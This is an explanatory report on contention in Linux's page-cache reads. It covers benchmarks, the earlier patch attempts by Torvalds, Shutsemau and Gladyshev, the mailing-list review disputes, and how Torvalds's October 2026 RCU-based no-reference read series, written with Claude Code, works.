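# Torvalds's Claude Code patches for Linux file reads: benchmarks, regressions and merge record

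## How Linux reads a cached file and why many readers slow each other down

Linux is an operating-system kernel, the program that controls a computer's hardware and does jobs such as reading files on behalf of every other program. In October 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, published eight experimental changes to the way it reads files, written with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Rudra (2026), in *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI*, describes the slowdown they target. When many threads read the same file, each of them has to update the same counter, and they get in each other's way. (A thread is one of the streams of instructions that a program can run side by side, each on its own processor core.)

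The counter belongs to the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copy of file data that programs have recently read or written. A read that finds its data there avoids the disk, which is much slower than memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Cache*, all normal reads and writes go through this cache, and a program must request direct I/O (the O_DIRECT option) to bypass it. The cache stores data in folios, each made up of one or more pages. A page is a fixed block of memory, 4 KB on ordinary PCs and servers.

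### One small read, step by step

Suppose a program calls read() for 64 bytes of a file that is already in the page cache. The processor switches from the program to the kernel, which then goes through five steps. Kiryl Shutsemau, a kernel developer, sets them out in a proposed change from October 2025 (Shutsemau (2025), *mm/filemap: Implement fast short reads*):

1. Find the folio in the file's index, a tree that maps positions in the file to folios.
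2. Add one to the folio's reference count, a number stored with the folio that records how many users hold it.
3. Check that the folio still belongs to this file.
4. Copy the 64 bytes into the program's memory.
5. Subtract one from the reference count.

Nothing in this list takes a lock. Torvalds made the same point in a February 2024 email, which Overstreet (2024) quotes in a reply on the kernel mailing lists. He said that if the data is cached and up to date, a read changes only one shared thing, the count, once at the start and once at the end. The read path therefore had little left to remove, and the count was most of it.

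The kernel keeps the count because it reuses memory. While one core is copying from a folio, another may try to free it, perhaps because someone has shortened the file or memory is running low. Without the count, the kernel could free the folio immediately and give the memory to another program. A 64-byte read could then return 30 bytes from the requested file and 34 bytes of the other program's data, which could include a password.

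The count prevents this. The page cache has its own reference to every folio it contains, and the reader adds another. When the kernel removes the folio from the cache, it drops the cache's reference but not the reader's, and the memory becomes free only when the count reaches zero. By the same rule, according to a comment in the kernel source, the function that removes a folio from the cache can never put that folio on the free list, because the function's caller still has a reference.

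Step 3 is needed because the reader finds the folio in step 1 but does not hold it until step 2. In that short gap, the kernel may free the folio and give it to another file, whose own hold makes the count positive again. The reader then succeeds in adding one, but holds a folio containing the wrong file's data. Torvalds (2025), replying to Shutsemau's patch, called this much more subtle than it looks, since most kernel code with the same structure can rely on a successful hold and the page cache can't. In another reply that day, Torvalds traced the method back to July 2008 and complained that some kernel code that uses it does not seem to do the check afterwards.

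### A counter that many cores share

To add one to a number in memory, a core loads the number, adds one, and stores the result. If two cores do this at once, both may load 5 and store 6, and one hold is lost. The count would then reach zero while a reader was still copying. Processors therefore offer atomic operations, which carry out all three steps as one indivisible change, so the second core always starts from the first core's result.

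An atomic operation takes a few nanoseconds at most when one core works alone, but it can take much longer when several cores share the memory it changes. Each core keeps copies of the memory it is using in its own small, fast cache, in blocks called cache lines, usually 64 bytes long. Any number of cores can have a copy of the same line as long as they only read it. Before a core can change the line, it must get exclusive access, which invalidates every other copy. So if eight cores are reading one folio, the line that contains its count has to move from core to core, and each read needs it twice. The cores could copy their 64 bytes of file data in parallel, but they have to take turns updating the count, and the resulting delay is called contention.

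The way Linux raises the count makes the slowdown somewhat worse. A count of zero marks a folio as dead, and a reader must not revive it, so the kernel cannot simply add one. It uses a compare-and-swap loop instead, as Gladyshev (2026) explains in the patch *mm: implement page refcount locking via dedicated bit*. The kernel reads the count, gives up if it is zero, and otherwise stores the new value only if the count has not changed in the meantime. If the count has changed, the kernel tries again. Attempts fail more often when the folio is busier, and a failed attempt needs the cache line just as a successful one does.

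Ilya Gladyshev (2026) also measured the effect for the cover letter *mm: improve folio refcount scalability*. On two machines running Linux 6.15, every thread in the test repeatedly read the first 64 bytes of the same file. The table below shows some of the results for the unmodified kernel. The last column is the number of threads divided by the total rate.

| Machine | Threads | Reads per second, all threads together | Time per read in each thread |
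|---|---|---|---|
| Two 12-core Intel processors | 1 | 1.34 million | 0.7 microseconds |
| | 12 | 6.48 million | 1.9 microseconds |
| | 14 | 3.15 million | 4.5 microseconds |
| | 24 | 2.33 million | 10 microseconds |
| Two 96-core AMD processors | 1 | 1.08 million | 0.9 microseconds |
| | 5 | 4.29 million | 1.2 microseconds |
| | 10 | 1.70 million | 5.9 microseconds |
| | 97 | 1.62 million | 60 microseconds |
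| | 353 | 0.77 million | 458 microseconds |

Adding a few threads on neighbouring cores still raises the total number of reads per second. But on the Intel machine, going from 12 threads to 14 halved the total, because the two extra threads ran on the other processor and the cache line had to cross between the two chips. The AMD machine started to slow down somewhere between five and ten threads. A likely reason is that its processor groups cores in eights, each group with its own larger cache, so ten threads cannot all fit in one group. With 353 threads, the whole machine did fewer reads per second than a single thread did alone.

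Gladyshev calls this a synthetic load. It is close to a worst case, because real programs do something with the bytes between reads. The test shows how bad the slowdown can get, but it provides little evidence of how often it gets that bad.

### Which reads suffer

Shutsemau's patch includes a different comparison, with 16 threads that either all read one 4 KB file or each read a 4 KB file of their own. Shutsemau gives the results in megabytes per second. Converted to reads per second, the figures for the kernel without the patch look like this:

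| Size of each read | All threads on one file | Each thread on its own file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 11.5 million | 28.9 million |
| 32 bytes | 11.5 million | 29.0 million |
| 256 bytes | 11.5 million | 28.7 million |
| 1,024 bytes | 11.0 million | 27.7 million |
| 4,096 bytes | 11.2 million | 26.6 million |

In the middle column, sixteen threads reading one file got about 11 million reads per second whether they fetched one byte at a time or four thousand, so copying cannot have been the bottleneck. Each read changes the count twice, which makes roughly 23 million changes per second, or one every 43 nanoseconds. Moving a cache line from one core to another takes a similar amount of time.

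Each read therefore incurs this overhead once, whatever its size, so small reads suffer most. A program that fetches 4 KB in 64-byte pieces incurs it 64 times, while a single large read incurs it once. Larger reads spend more time copying data, which makes the overhead matter less. This effect is barely visible up to 4 KB, where the penalty falls from about 2.5-fold to 2.4-fold, and a test on 4 KB files can't measure larger reads. When Gladyshev's work was discussed in April 2026, Matthew Wilcox, who maintains the page cache code, asked whether reads would have to be small for the count to be the bottleneck. Torvalds (2026) replied by quoting Gladyshev's stated aim of improving the performance of small file reads.

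Reads of different files avoid this contention because each file has its own folios, each with its own count, and a count that only one core changes can stay in that core's cache. Threads reading the same file therefore contend only when they use the same folio. When Shutsemau's 16 threads shared a 1 MB file instead of a 4 KB one, they were only 4 to 7 percent slower than threads with separate files, presumably because most of them were reading different folios at any moment. In a comment on Edge's (2024) article *Measuring and improving buffered I/O*, Wilcox said the problem would be worse on machines with 64 KB pages, since more readers would share the same count.

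Torvalds at first doubted that any of this mattered. In the 2024 email that Overstreet quotes, he expected entering the kernel to take orders of magnitude longer than two atomic operations, particularly with mitigations, the protections against processor security flaws that slow every call into the kernel. For a single thread this seems right. A read on Gladyshev's Intel machine took 0.7 microseconds, and two undisturbed atomic operations take up a very small part of that. But the time needed to enter the kernel stays about the same as threads are added, while the wait for the cache line grows with each one.

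### Which programs might run into it

The only documented case from production is a customer's transaction-processing appliance that makes 64-byte reads, which Wilcox reported in 2024. The Hungarian magazine PCWPlus, in *A Linux alkotója is lelkesen fejleszt AI segítségével* (2026), writes that the slowdown is common with shared libraries, databases and web servers. This suggestion is plausible for all three, but it isn't a measurement.

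Databases differ in whether they read files through the Linux page cache. PostgreSQL does so by default, according to a message on its mailing list, *Re: many sessions waiting DataFileRead and extend*. In the message that opened the mailing-list discussion *Measuring limits and enhancing buffered IO*, Chamberlain (2024) named PostgreSQL as a program that could not use direct I/O at the time. InnoDB, the usual storage engine of MySQL and MariaDB, does use direct I/O, according to a 2021 kernel-list message, *Re: Folios give an 80% performance win*. Its reads of table data would therefore not involve the folio's count.

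Even PostgreSQL may be less exposed than this suggests, because it has its own cache in front of the kernel's. A block that every query needs will normally be in PostgreSQL's cache, where it can be read without calling the kernel. PostgreSQL's developers have documented the same problem inside PostgreSQL itself. The design discussion *Buffer locking is special (hints, checksums, AIO writes)* describes a hot cache line in the bookkeeping for the top page of a busy index. In some cases, splitting one workload into four separate copies on a forty-core machine raised throughput about eightfold. This shows that databases can suffer from this kind of contention, but it isn't evidence about the kernel's counter.

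Programs mostly access shared libraries, the files of common code that many programs load, by mapping them into memory instead of calling read(). Mapping also raises and lowers reference counts. The patch *filemap: optimize folio refount update in filemap_map_pages* (Tu, 2025) removed some needless updates there and gained 8 percent in a test of mapped files. The test ran a single process, so the gain came from fewer atomic operations, not less contention. The loader still makes one small read() at the start of each library, so a machine that launches thousands of short programs at once could in principle have many cores reading the same few hundred bytes.

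Web servers are the weakest of the three examples. They fit the pattern when many threads read() the same popular file, but they often use sendfile() instead, which passes cached data to the network without a read() into the program's memory.

### RCU and the grace period

One way to do without the count is to ensure by other means that nobody frees a folio while a reader is using it. Linux has had a general method for this, read-copy-update (RCU), for more than twenty years. The kernel documentation's *What is RCU?* describes it as splitting a deletion into two parts. The kernel first removes the data from wherever readers could find it. It then waits for a grace period, which lasts until every reader that might already have found the data has finished, before freeing the memory.

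With one reader and one folio, it would go like this:

| Moment | Reader on core 0 | Kernel on core 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enters an RCU read section and finds the folio | |
| 2 | Starts to copy | Removes the folio from the page cache and queues it for freeing |
| 3 | Is still copying | Gets on with other work; the folio's memory stays as it was |
| 4 | Finishes copying and leaves the read section | |
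| 5 | | The grace period ends, and the folio's memory becomes free for reuse |

The kernel does not need to wait for a second reader that arrives after moment 2, because that reader can no longer find the folio.

The kernel can tell when readers have finished even though they record nothing in shared memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *RCU Concepts* explains how. A reader may not go to sleep, return to its program or let the core go idle inside a read section. Once a core does any of these things, any read section it was in before must be over, and once every core has done one of them, the grace period can end. Readers therefore need no locks or atomic operations, and cores don't have to pass a cache line back and forth.

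The drawback is that memory sits unused for a while before it is freed. The kernel often handles grace periods in batches, which saves work but lengthens the wait. According to the documentation, code that queues data for freeing should limit how fast it does so. The delay hardly matters for a small record, but the page cache can take up most of a machine's memory.

Linux already looks up folios under RCU in step 1 of a read, but RCU protects only the index. Torvalds pointed out in 2025 that the kernel does not delay freeing the folios themselves, which is why a reader needs the count and the check after it. The October series adds that delay.

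### How a change reaches a Linux release

Anyone can keep an altered copy of the Linux source in a development branch, a separate line of the code's history, without anyone being committed to merging it. The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* describes the usual route into mainline, the official source tree. The developer posts the change to a mailing list, where others review it, often through several versions. If it passes review, the maintainer of that part of the kernel accepts it into their own tree, and it goes into linux-next, a preview of the coming release where developers can test pending changes together. New features enter mainline during the merge window, which opens after each release and lasts about two weeks. Torvalds then publishes a release candidate about once a week, starting with rc1 and usually ending between rc6 and rc9. During this period,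 developers should submit only fixes. A feature that misses the window normally waits two or three months for the next one. Regressions, changes that make something slower or break it, count heavily against a patch, and developers may well remove it before the release. Only Torvalds can merge code into mainline, but he selects few of the patches himself. In version 2.6.38, the documentation's example, he chose 112 of more than 9,500, and the rest reached him through the maintainers.

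## Earlier patches for the same slowdown, 2024 to 2026

Kernel developers tried at least three times before October 2026 to speed up small cached reads. Two patches let a reader skip the reference count, and a later series kept the count but made it faster to increment. None of them appears to have reached mainline. Freeing folios under RCU, the approach used in the October series, came up as an alternative in both 2024 and 2025.

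### February 2024: a patch for tiny reads

In February 2024, Chamberlain opened a mailing-list discussion about buffered I/O, meaning reads and writes that go through the page cache. Wilcox described the customer with the 64-byte reads there. Torvalds attributed the cost to the atomic change to the count, and Wilcox agreed in a message that Overstreet quotes, saying the customer had reported the same thing on a very old kernel. Wilcox (2024) added in the comment *Real customer* that the customer's machines were x86 with 4 KB pages.

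Torvalds saw two ways to avoid the count. The kernel could delay freeing page cache memory with RCU and copy straight to the program, or it could copy a tiny read into a temporary buffer on the stack, each thread's small scratch area in the kernel. He preferred RCU, but wondered whether reads of about 100 bytes were worth so much effort.

Torvalds wrote a patch anyway, which avoided raising the folio's reference count for reads of 128 bytes or less. He posted it on 26 February, saying he was too scared to test it, but an hour later he had booted it. He then ran 64 threads on a 32-core machine, each reading 64 bytes from the same page in a loop. In an email that Wilcox quotes, he wrote that he was "still not entirely convinced it makes a difference". Even before the patch, the function that finds the folio and raises its count had not ranked high in the kernel's profile.

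Torvalds based his doubt on the profile alone and did not measure how many reads per second the machine completed. His test closely resembled the one in which Gladyshev later found severe contention, and measuring throughput might well have shown a gain.

Overstreet reported that on a Ryzen 5950X, with eight jobs reading 4 KB at random from a 1 GB file, the rate rose from 16.7 million to 21.4 million reads per second. But Wilcox pointed out that the patch applied only to reads of 128 bytes or less, and asked what Overstreet was measuring. Reads of 4 KB would never have reached the new code, and the eight jobs would seldom have read the same folio at the same time anyway. The patch went no further. When Shutsemau took up the idea twenty months later, the kernel's read function still had no special path for small reads.

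### October 2025: copy first, check afterwards

Shutsemau posted "fast short reads" on 17 October 2025, with Torvalds as co-developer. The patch adds a sequence counter to each file, and the kernel changes this counter whenever it deletes one of the file's folios from the page cache. A short read then goes as follows:

1. Find the folio in the file's index.
2. Note the value of the sequence counter.
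3. Copy the data to a 1 KB buffer on the stack.
4. Check that the counter has not changed.
5. Copy the data from the buffer to the program.

In the code, the kernel notes the counter just before it looks up the folio, so that no deletion can slip in between.

If the kernel frees the folio halfway through step 3 and gives the memory to another program, the buffer may hold 30 bytes of the file and 34 bytes of someone's password. The check in step 4 catches the deletion. The kernel then discards the buffer and restarts the read in the ordinary way, with the reference count, so the reading program never sees the wrong bytes. The kernel also falls back to the ordinary read if the folio needs housekeeping, for example if reading it should trigger loading the next part of the file.

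All readers of the file share the sequence counter, as they do the reference count. But they only read the counter, so every core can keep its own copy of the cache line until the kernel next deletes a folio.

Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, asked whether the kernel could skip the buffer and avoid copying the data twice. Torvalds answered that he had tried this, and that everything booted and the profiles looked beautiful, but the approach was wrong for two reasons. First, if someone shortens the file during the copy, the kernel may write more bytes into the program's memory than it reports, so a program that uses a circular buffer could lose older data it still needs. Second, and worse, the kernel might give the program security-sensitive data from a reused folio. Overwriting that data a moment later would not help, because the program should never have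 seen it. He wrote that using RCU to delay freeing page cache memory would solve the second problem, but that this was a big, separate change.

Shutsemau tested the patch with 16 threads on a machine that the message does not identify. These are the results for 4 KB files, converted from megabytes to millions of reads per second:

| Size of each read | One shared file, before | One shared file, after | Separate files, before | Separate files, after |
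|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 11.5 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 31.9 |
| 32 bytes | 11.5 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 32.2 |
| 256 bytes | 11.5 | 31.3 | 28.7 | 31.3 |
| 1,024 bytes | 11.0 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 30.0 |
| 4,096 bytes | 11.2 | 12.4 | 26.6 | 26.1 |

Reads of up to 1,024 bytes from a shared file became 2.7 to 2.8 times as fast, matching the speed of reads from separate files. Reads from separate files became 8 to 11 percent faster, because even an uncontended atomic operation takes some time. A 4,096-byte read does not fit in the buffer and takes the ordinary path, so the 11 percent gain at that size can't come from the new method. It suggests how much such figures can vary for other reasons.

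On a shared 1 MB file, where threads seldom read the same folio at the same time, short reads were 15 to 19 percent faster. Compiling the kernel, the only real job measured in the message, took 60.6 seconds instead of 61.3, a saving of 1.2 percent.

Torvalds liked the patch but asked for a smaller, 768-byte buffer. The kernel limits how much of the stack one function may use, and an automatic test had found the new function slightly over that limit on 32-bit x86. Shutsemau was reluctant because a new size would invalidate the benchmarks. Morton called the 1 KB figure a "guess-or-giggle" and wanted data on the sizes of real reads. He expected a tenth of that figure to cover most of them.

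### The trouble with reading memory you don't hold

The more serious objections concerned step 3. Because the reader holds no reference to the folio, the kernel may reuse the memory for something else during the copy. The check in step 4 detects this only if the copy finishes.

Pedro Falcato gave a counterexample. The kernel normally keeps all ordinary memory mapped so that it can access it directly. Some users of memory, including a feature for keeping secrets out of the kernel's reach, remove their pages from that map. If the folio went to such a user during the copy, the kernel would try to read an unmapped address. Torvalds at first asked why the sequence counter didn't catch this. Falcato replied that the kernel would fault before it reached the check, so the problem wasn't garbage in the buffer. He suggested using a version of the copy routine that survives such faults, and Shutsemau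 accepted the point.

David Hildenbrand, another memory-management developer, doubted that this would be enough. The copy routine works out an address from the folio's size, and the kernel may split or reuse the folio while the routine is running. The address could then be wrong, and might even belong to a hardware device, where reading a register can have side effects. Shutsemau had never seen ordinary memory turn into device memory like this, and Hildenbrand was not certain that it could. But Hildenbrand also raised other cases, such as memory that a virtual machine has handed back to its host and memory that the hardware has reported as faulty.

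Testing for these cases before the copy would not work because, as Shutsemau conceded, a page without a hold on it can change between the test and the read. If a read had a side effect that the fault-tolerant copy could not suppress, "we are screwed".

One smaller worry was how the copy would behave on Arm processors that attach tags to memory and raise an error when a program uses an address with the wrong tag. Shutsemau did not know, but Yang Shi recalled that the fault-tolerant version should skip the tag check too.

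Hugh Dickins found a case that the counter misses. When the kernel moves a folio's contents elsewhere in memory, it doesn't call the deletion function that changes the counter. It freezes the reference count instead, which keeps out every reader that needs a reference, but the new readers would ignore the freeze. Dickins wanted someone to check all the other code that freezes the count, and called the patch "a fundamental change to speculative page cache assumptions".

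### Holes in files

Dave Chinner, an XFS file system developer, raised a different problem, involving hole punching, which replaces a range of a file with zeros. If the range covers only part of a folio, the kernel zeroes that part without deleting the folio, so the sequence counter stays the same. A read during the overwrite can then return a mixture of old data and zeros.

Torvalds replied that ordinary reads had always done this, because the reference count does not prevent it either. Chinner agreed that the patch changed nothing here, but did not think that excused it: "Reading corrupt data faster is still reading corrupt data". XFS avoids the mixture by taking a lock around reads. To show that such locking slows reads very little, Chinner cited published benchmarks in which XFS was 27 percent faster overall than two rivals, ext4 and Btrfs. The benchmarks show that a file system can take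 the lock and still be fast, but not how much the lock slows reads, since the three differ in many other ways.

Their dispute was partly about what Linux promises. Torvalds called the rule that a read must see either all the old data or all the new data a "bedtime story", because enforcing it would add too much overhead. Chinner answered that these operations required it, and gave the harder example of a program cutting a range out of a file and closing the gap, where stray zeros in a read would belong to neither the old nor the new version. Jan Kara replied that ext4 avoids this case by dropping every affected folio from the cache. Kara confirmed that ext4 can show a half-finished result when someone shortens a file, but thought that programs already tolerated this and that the new read path did not change it.

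Chinner's broader and stronger complaint is that anyone who works on this code already has to keep many possible races in mind, and the patch would add more for what he called a niche workload. Dickins agreed.

### The proposal to free folios under RCU

Torvalds answered both of them on 27 October. He disputed that a threefold gain on a problem known to affect a real customer was niche. He was also surprised that people found the patch scary, since he considered the ordinary read path far more subtle. But he would not push the patch very hard. He suggested that the kernel might delay page cache freeing with RCU instead, partly because he was not sure all the other code using the old method was correct.

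Hildenbrand took up the suggestion at once, hoping to "defer optimizing this to freeing folios under RCU instead". He and Torvalds disagreed about what counts as dangerous. Torvalds was comparing two methods that both touch a folio before confirming it is the right one. Hildenbrand considered the old method safer because it changes only the folio's reference count before that check. It reads the contents once it has confirmed the folio and holds a reference to it, whereas Shutsemau's patch reads them first.

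Freeing folios under RCU would answer this objection. A folio that a reader had found could not become secret memory, or go back to a virtual machine's host, until the reader had finished. RCU freeing would not help with holes in files, and a folio might still change size during a read. In 2025 Torvalds thought RCU freeing was worth looking into, but that this patch was not necessarily the reason to do it.

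Morton called Shutsemau's patch "ill-fated" in a February 2026 reply to Gladyshev. It was still only a patch on the mailing list in April, when Wilcox asked whether Gladyshev had looked at it.

### December 2025 to June 2026: a cheaper way to raise the count

Gladyshev kept the five steps of an ordinary read but changed how step 2 works. That step needs its compare-and-swap loop only because a count of zero marks a dead folio. Gladyshev moved the mark to the highest bit of the same number, which lets a reader add one without checking the count first. If the top bit of the result is set, the folio was dead and the reader gives up.

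Each failed attempt leaves the dead folio's count one higher. This is harmless unless about two billion failures accumulate and the count overflows into its top bit. The first version tried once to reset the count after each failed attempt. Shutsemau liked the idea but asked whether a stronger safeguard would slow down normal reads. Gladyshev replied that the safeguard would run only after a failure, which is rare. The February 2026 version resets the count in a loop once it gets large.

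The measurements come from the same test and the same two machines as in the previous section:

| Machine | Threads | Reads per second with the series | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 12-core Intel processors | 1 | 1.34 million | 0.1% |
| | 12 | 8.14 million | 25.5% |
| | 14 | 4.25 million | 35.0% |
| | 24 | 4.53 million | 94.7% |
| Two 96-core AMD processors | 1 | 1.08 million | 0.4% |
| | 5 | 4.68 million | 9.2% |
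| | 10 | 1.90 million | 12.1% |
| | 97 | 2.05 million | 26.9% |
| | 353 | 1.35 million | 74.7% |

The gains grow with the number of threads, but throughput still collapses. On the Intel machine, going from 12 threads to 14 still cuts total throughput almost in half. On the AMD machine, 353 threads together achieve only about a quarter more than a single thread. Each change to the count takes less time, but the cores still have to make their changes one at a time. Gladyshev kept the same figures through version 5 in June 2026, although the code had changed by then.

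Torvalds noticed that the series removes no atomic operations and adds one, because a core that brings the count down to zero must now set the top bit in a separate step. He guessed that reading the count before changing it took most of the time. The read fetches a shared copy of the cache line, and the change then has to fetch the line again with exclusive access. If so, a simpler patch might be enough, one that skips the initial read, assumes the count is one, and tries again if that is wrong.

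Falcato tested this guess with a small program on a laptop with a Ryzen 7 PRO 7840U processor. The program only changes a number in memory and reads no files. The results are in nanoseconds per change:

| Threads | Plain addition | Existing loop | Guess first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 42 | 51 | 56 |
| 8 | 85 | 112 | 140 |
| 16 | 226 | 679 | 789 |

Guessing helped slightly with one thread and hurt with several. When many cores are using a folio, its count is rarely one, so the first attempt usually fails and just adds traffic. Results from a 160-core Intel machine were noisier but also counted against guessing. Falcato added that neither Torvalds's approach nor Gladyshev's really scaled, which fits Gladyshev's own figures.

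Torvalds dropped his version, and on 4 March 2026 he endorsed the separate bit with a formal "Acked-by". He asked Gladyshev to rename some functions and to make sure the top bit stays set on a freed folio until the kernel next allocates it. Otherwise a late reader could add one to a free page's reference count, subtract it, and free the page a second time.

Ivan Gorbunov, who developed the series with Gladyshev, posted version 2 in April, with debugging checks and fixes for pages that start out frozen. Version 3 corrected a reversed check, and version 4, on 8 June, fixed debugging checks that had never worked.

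### The race that an AI review found

Morton welcomed the numbers in version 4 and passed on a link to an AI review of the code on the site Sashiko. Among smaller points, the review described a race in the new step between reaching zero and setting the top bit. Gladyshev set it out on the mailing list on 20 June:

| Moment | What happens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thread A drops the last hold, but is interrupted before it can set the top bit | 1 → 0 |
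| 2 | Thread B takes a hold and drops it again | 0 → 1 → 0 |
| 3 | Thread B sets the top bit, cleans up the page and returns it to the allocator | dead |
| 4 | Thread C receives the page for another purpose, then drops its own hold | 1 → 0 |
| 5 | Thread A resumes, finds a zero, sets the top bit and cleans up the page as if it still had its old purpose | dead |

Programmers call this an ABA problem. A value changes from A to B and back to A, so a thread that compares only the value cannot tell that it changed. Zi Yan asked how thread B could take a hold on a page whose count was zero. The existing kernel doesn't allow this, but under Gladyshev's scheme a zero without the top bit is temporary, and a reader may raise it again.

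Thread A would have to sleep while the page went through the allocator and back into use. Gladyshev thought this was unrealistic, though a badly behaved virtual-machine host might cause it. But a first attempt to prove it impossible had failed, and Gladyshev wrote that, unless someone knew a reason it couldn't happen, the patch had "a major (but unrealistic) flaw".

Torvalds replied that only one thread can succeed in setting the top bit, and only that thread cleans up. Gladyshev answered that this didn't settle the question, because the zero that thread A had seen and the zero it later replaced could belong to different uses of the page. Wilcox doubted that thread B would find the page still in its place, because the kernel removes a page from view before it drops the last hold, unless the code lacked the barriers that keep those two operations in order. He also asked why it mattered whether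 thread B's check succeeded, since the hold is dropped after a failed check too.

In a second reply, Torvalds granted that there was "a kind of ABA thing there" but argued that it was harmless. A page can safely change purpose while thread A sleeps, as long as the cleanup code goes by what the page is now, not what it was when the thread started. He thought the kernel already worked this way and that the rule was worth stating explicitly.

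Hildenbrand tested that belief against the code the next day. The usual function for dropping a hold checks the page's current type, so it handles huge pages correctly. Page tables are also safe, because the kernel runs their special clean-up before freeing them. But Hildenbrand found that page_frag_free returns memory to the allocator without checking the type, and he asked whether this might be the problem. If it is, Torvalds's rule has an exception and the review found a real bug, though one that people are unlikely to run into.

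Gladyshev posted version 5 on 26 June, with "no changes to the core idea". His list of changes includes improved debugging checks and a fix to a driver for virtual machines' memory, but nothing about the race. Mike Rapoport reported that one of the kernel's own tests, for handling memory failures, failed with the series applied. Morton forwarded another set of comments from the AI review.

No sixth version or merge notice has been found since then. The slowdown still existed when Torvalds worked on it in October 2026, but this is weak evidence that Gladyshev's series was not merged, because the series would only have reduced the slowdown. Version 5 was probably not ready to merge, because it had a failing test and an open question about the race.

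| Attempt | What it does with the count | Test machine | Measured gain | Main objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torvalds, February 2024 | Skips it for reads of up to 128 bytes | 32 cores, 64 threads | No throughput figures | Torvalds doubted that it helped | Not merged |
| Shutsemau, October 2025 | Skips it for reads of up to 1,024 bytes and checks for deletions afterwards | Not named; 16 threads | 2.7 to 2.8 times as fast on a shared 4 KB file | The kernel may read memory that now has another use | Not merged |
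| Gladyshev, December 2025 to June 2026 | Keeps it, but raises it with a single addition | Two 12-core Intel processors; two 96-core AMD processors | Up to 95% on Intel and 75% on AMD | A race when the count reaches zero | Version 5 posted in June 2026; no merge found |

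## How the October 2026 patches work and what Claude Code did

On 10 October 2026, Torvalds published code that combines two ideas he had raised earlier: freeing page cache memory under RCU, and copying file data to the program without touching the reference count. Rudra reports that the code consists of eight patches on top of Linux 7.3-rc6 and some later fixes. The patches are in the noref-filemap-read-with-llm branch of Torvalds's repository. "Noref" is short for "no reference", and filemap.c contains the kernel's code for reading from the page cache.

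A covering commit, 4c0f3697118e, describes the whole series. (A commit is a recorded step in the code's history, with a message explaining it.) Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup* (2026) gives the covering commit's title as "mm: read from the page cache without folio references". Torvalds publishes mainline from the same repository, but a separate branch there is not part of any release. His message names no target release, and OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс экспериментирует с генерацией изменений к ядру через AI* (2026) describes it as unclear whether he meant the code for mainline at all.

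### A read without a reference

Suppose again that a program asks for 64 bytes of a file that is already in the page cache. With the October series, the kernel goes through four steps:

1. Enter an RCU read section.
2. Find the folio in the file's index.
3. Copy the 64 bytes straight into the program's memory.
4. Leave the read section.

According to OpenNET, the read takes no lock, does not change the count and uses no intermediate buffer. Entering and leaving the read section requires at most a small change to the thread's own data, which does not need to be visible to other cores.

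The kernel still has to check the folio's status and the file's length before it copies, because a folio can be in the index before its data has arrived from the disk, and the file may end partway through the folio. Neither check writes to shared memory.

The function that raises the count in an ordinary read was once called page_cache_get_speculative(). Torvalds wrote in October 2025 that he preferred that name because it made clear that the folio might already belong to another file. If the kernel delays reusing freed memory, a folio that a reader finds inside a read section can't pass through the allocator to another file before the section ends. The delay should also make the ordinary read safer, along with other kernel code that looks up folios the same way.

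### Why freed memory has to wait

A reader that leaves the count alone is invisible to the kernel code that frees memory. Suppose three cores are copying from a folio that nothing else is using, and the kernel removes it from the page cache:

| | Ordinary reads | Reads in the October series |
|---|---|---|
| Count during the copies | 4 (the cache and three readers) | 1 (the cache) |
| Count just after the removal | 3 | 0 |
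| When the memory can be reused | When the last reader subtracts its hold | When the grace period ends |

Without a grace period, the zero in the right-hand column would let the kernel reuse the memory immediately, while all three cores were still copying from it. The patch series holds the memory back until readers in RCU sections have finished (Antipov, 2026, *Линус Торвальдс доверил ядро Linux нейросети. Результат удивил даже скептиков*). Those readers get the file's bytes as they were at the time of the removal. This result is correct because a program can't distinguish it from a read that finished a moment earlier.

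For this to be safe, the delay has to apply to every folio that such a reader could have found. If any code path freed one without waiting for the grace period, a reader could again copy another program's data. The kernel also can't limit the delay to folios that someone is reading, because it no longer tracks which ones those are. Even a machine on which no two threads ever read the same file would have to wait for its freed memory. Making the short new read safe therefore means changing how the kernel frees much of its memory, which helps explain why Torvalds had called RCU freeing a big, separate change in 2025.

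The series keeps the reference count because other users of a folio may need the folio for much longer than a read section can last, for example while a disk writes out its contents. These users still raise the count, and the grace period has to come after they have all dropped their references.

Delayed reuse also removes the more serious of Torvalds's two 2025 objections to copying straight into the program's memory, that a reused folio could leak secrets. His other objection was that the kernel might write more bytes than it reported. This can happen when the kernel checks the copy afterwards and has to exclude some of the bytes from its count. Because delayed reuse guarantees that the folio's memory stays in place, the kernel can decide the number of bytes before it copies, as the ordinary read does, and report all of them. The published accounts do not describe how the series handles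 this case.

### When the kernel falls back to the ordinary read

A thread inside an RCU read section may not go to sleep, so the new method works only if nothing has to wait.

If the data is not in the page cache, the kernel must fetch it from the disk, and the thread normally sleeps until it arrives. The read has to leave the RCU section first and gains nothing from the new method. Avoiding two uncontended atomic operations would save it little time anyway, because a read from even a fast disk takes far longer than those operations.

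The other wait is for the program's own memory. When a program asks Linux for a buffer, it usually gets only a range of addresses at first. The kernel supplies each page of physical memory when the program or the kernel first writes to it. The kernel may also have moved an existing page out to disk. When an ordinary copy reaches a missing page, it triggers a page fault, and the kernel supplies the page, sleeping if necessary, before the copy continues.

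The October series can't bring in a missing page of the program's buffer inside the read section. According to Antipov, the kernel tries the copy, fails, and falls back to the old method with the reference count. The failed attempt makes such a read slower than it was before the patches. Once the page is present, later reads into it can use the new method. A program that reuses one small buffer should see this slowdown about once, while a program that allocates a new buffer for each read could see it every time.

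Shutsemau's patch avoided a fault at this point because it first copied the data to the kernel's stack, which is always in memory. Torvalds's series skips that copy, but its attempts occasionally fail. A failed copy may already have filled part of the buffer, for instance if 64 bytes span two pages and only the first is present. This should be harmless, because those bytes come from the right file and the ordinary read can continue from there or write them again.

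None of the published accounts gives a maximum size for the new reads. OpenNET describes the series as an optimisation for small blocks, and Linuxiac writes that it applies to "certain reads". Shutsemau's limit of 1,024 bytes came from the size of the stack buffer, which a direct copy doesn't use. There would still be a reason to set some limit, because a very long copy would keep the thread in its read section longer and delay the end of the grace period for the whole machine.

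### Folios that move, split or change hands

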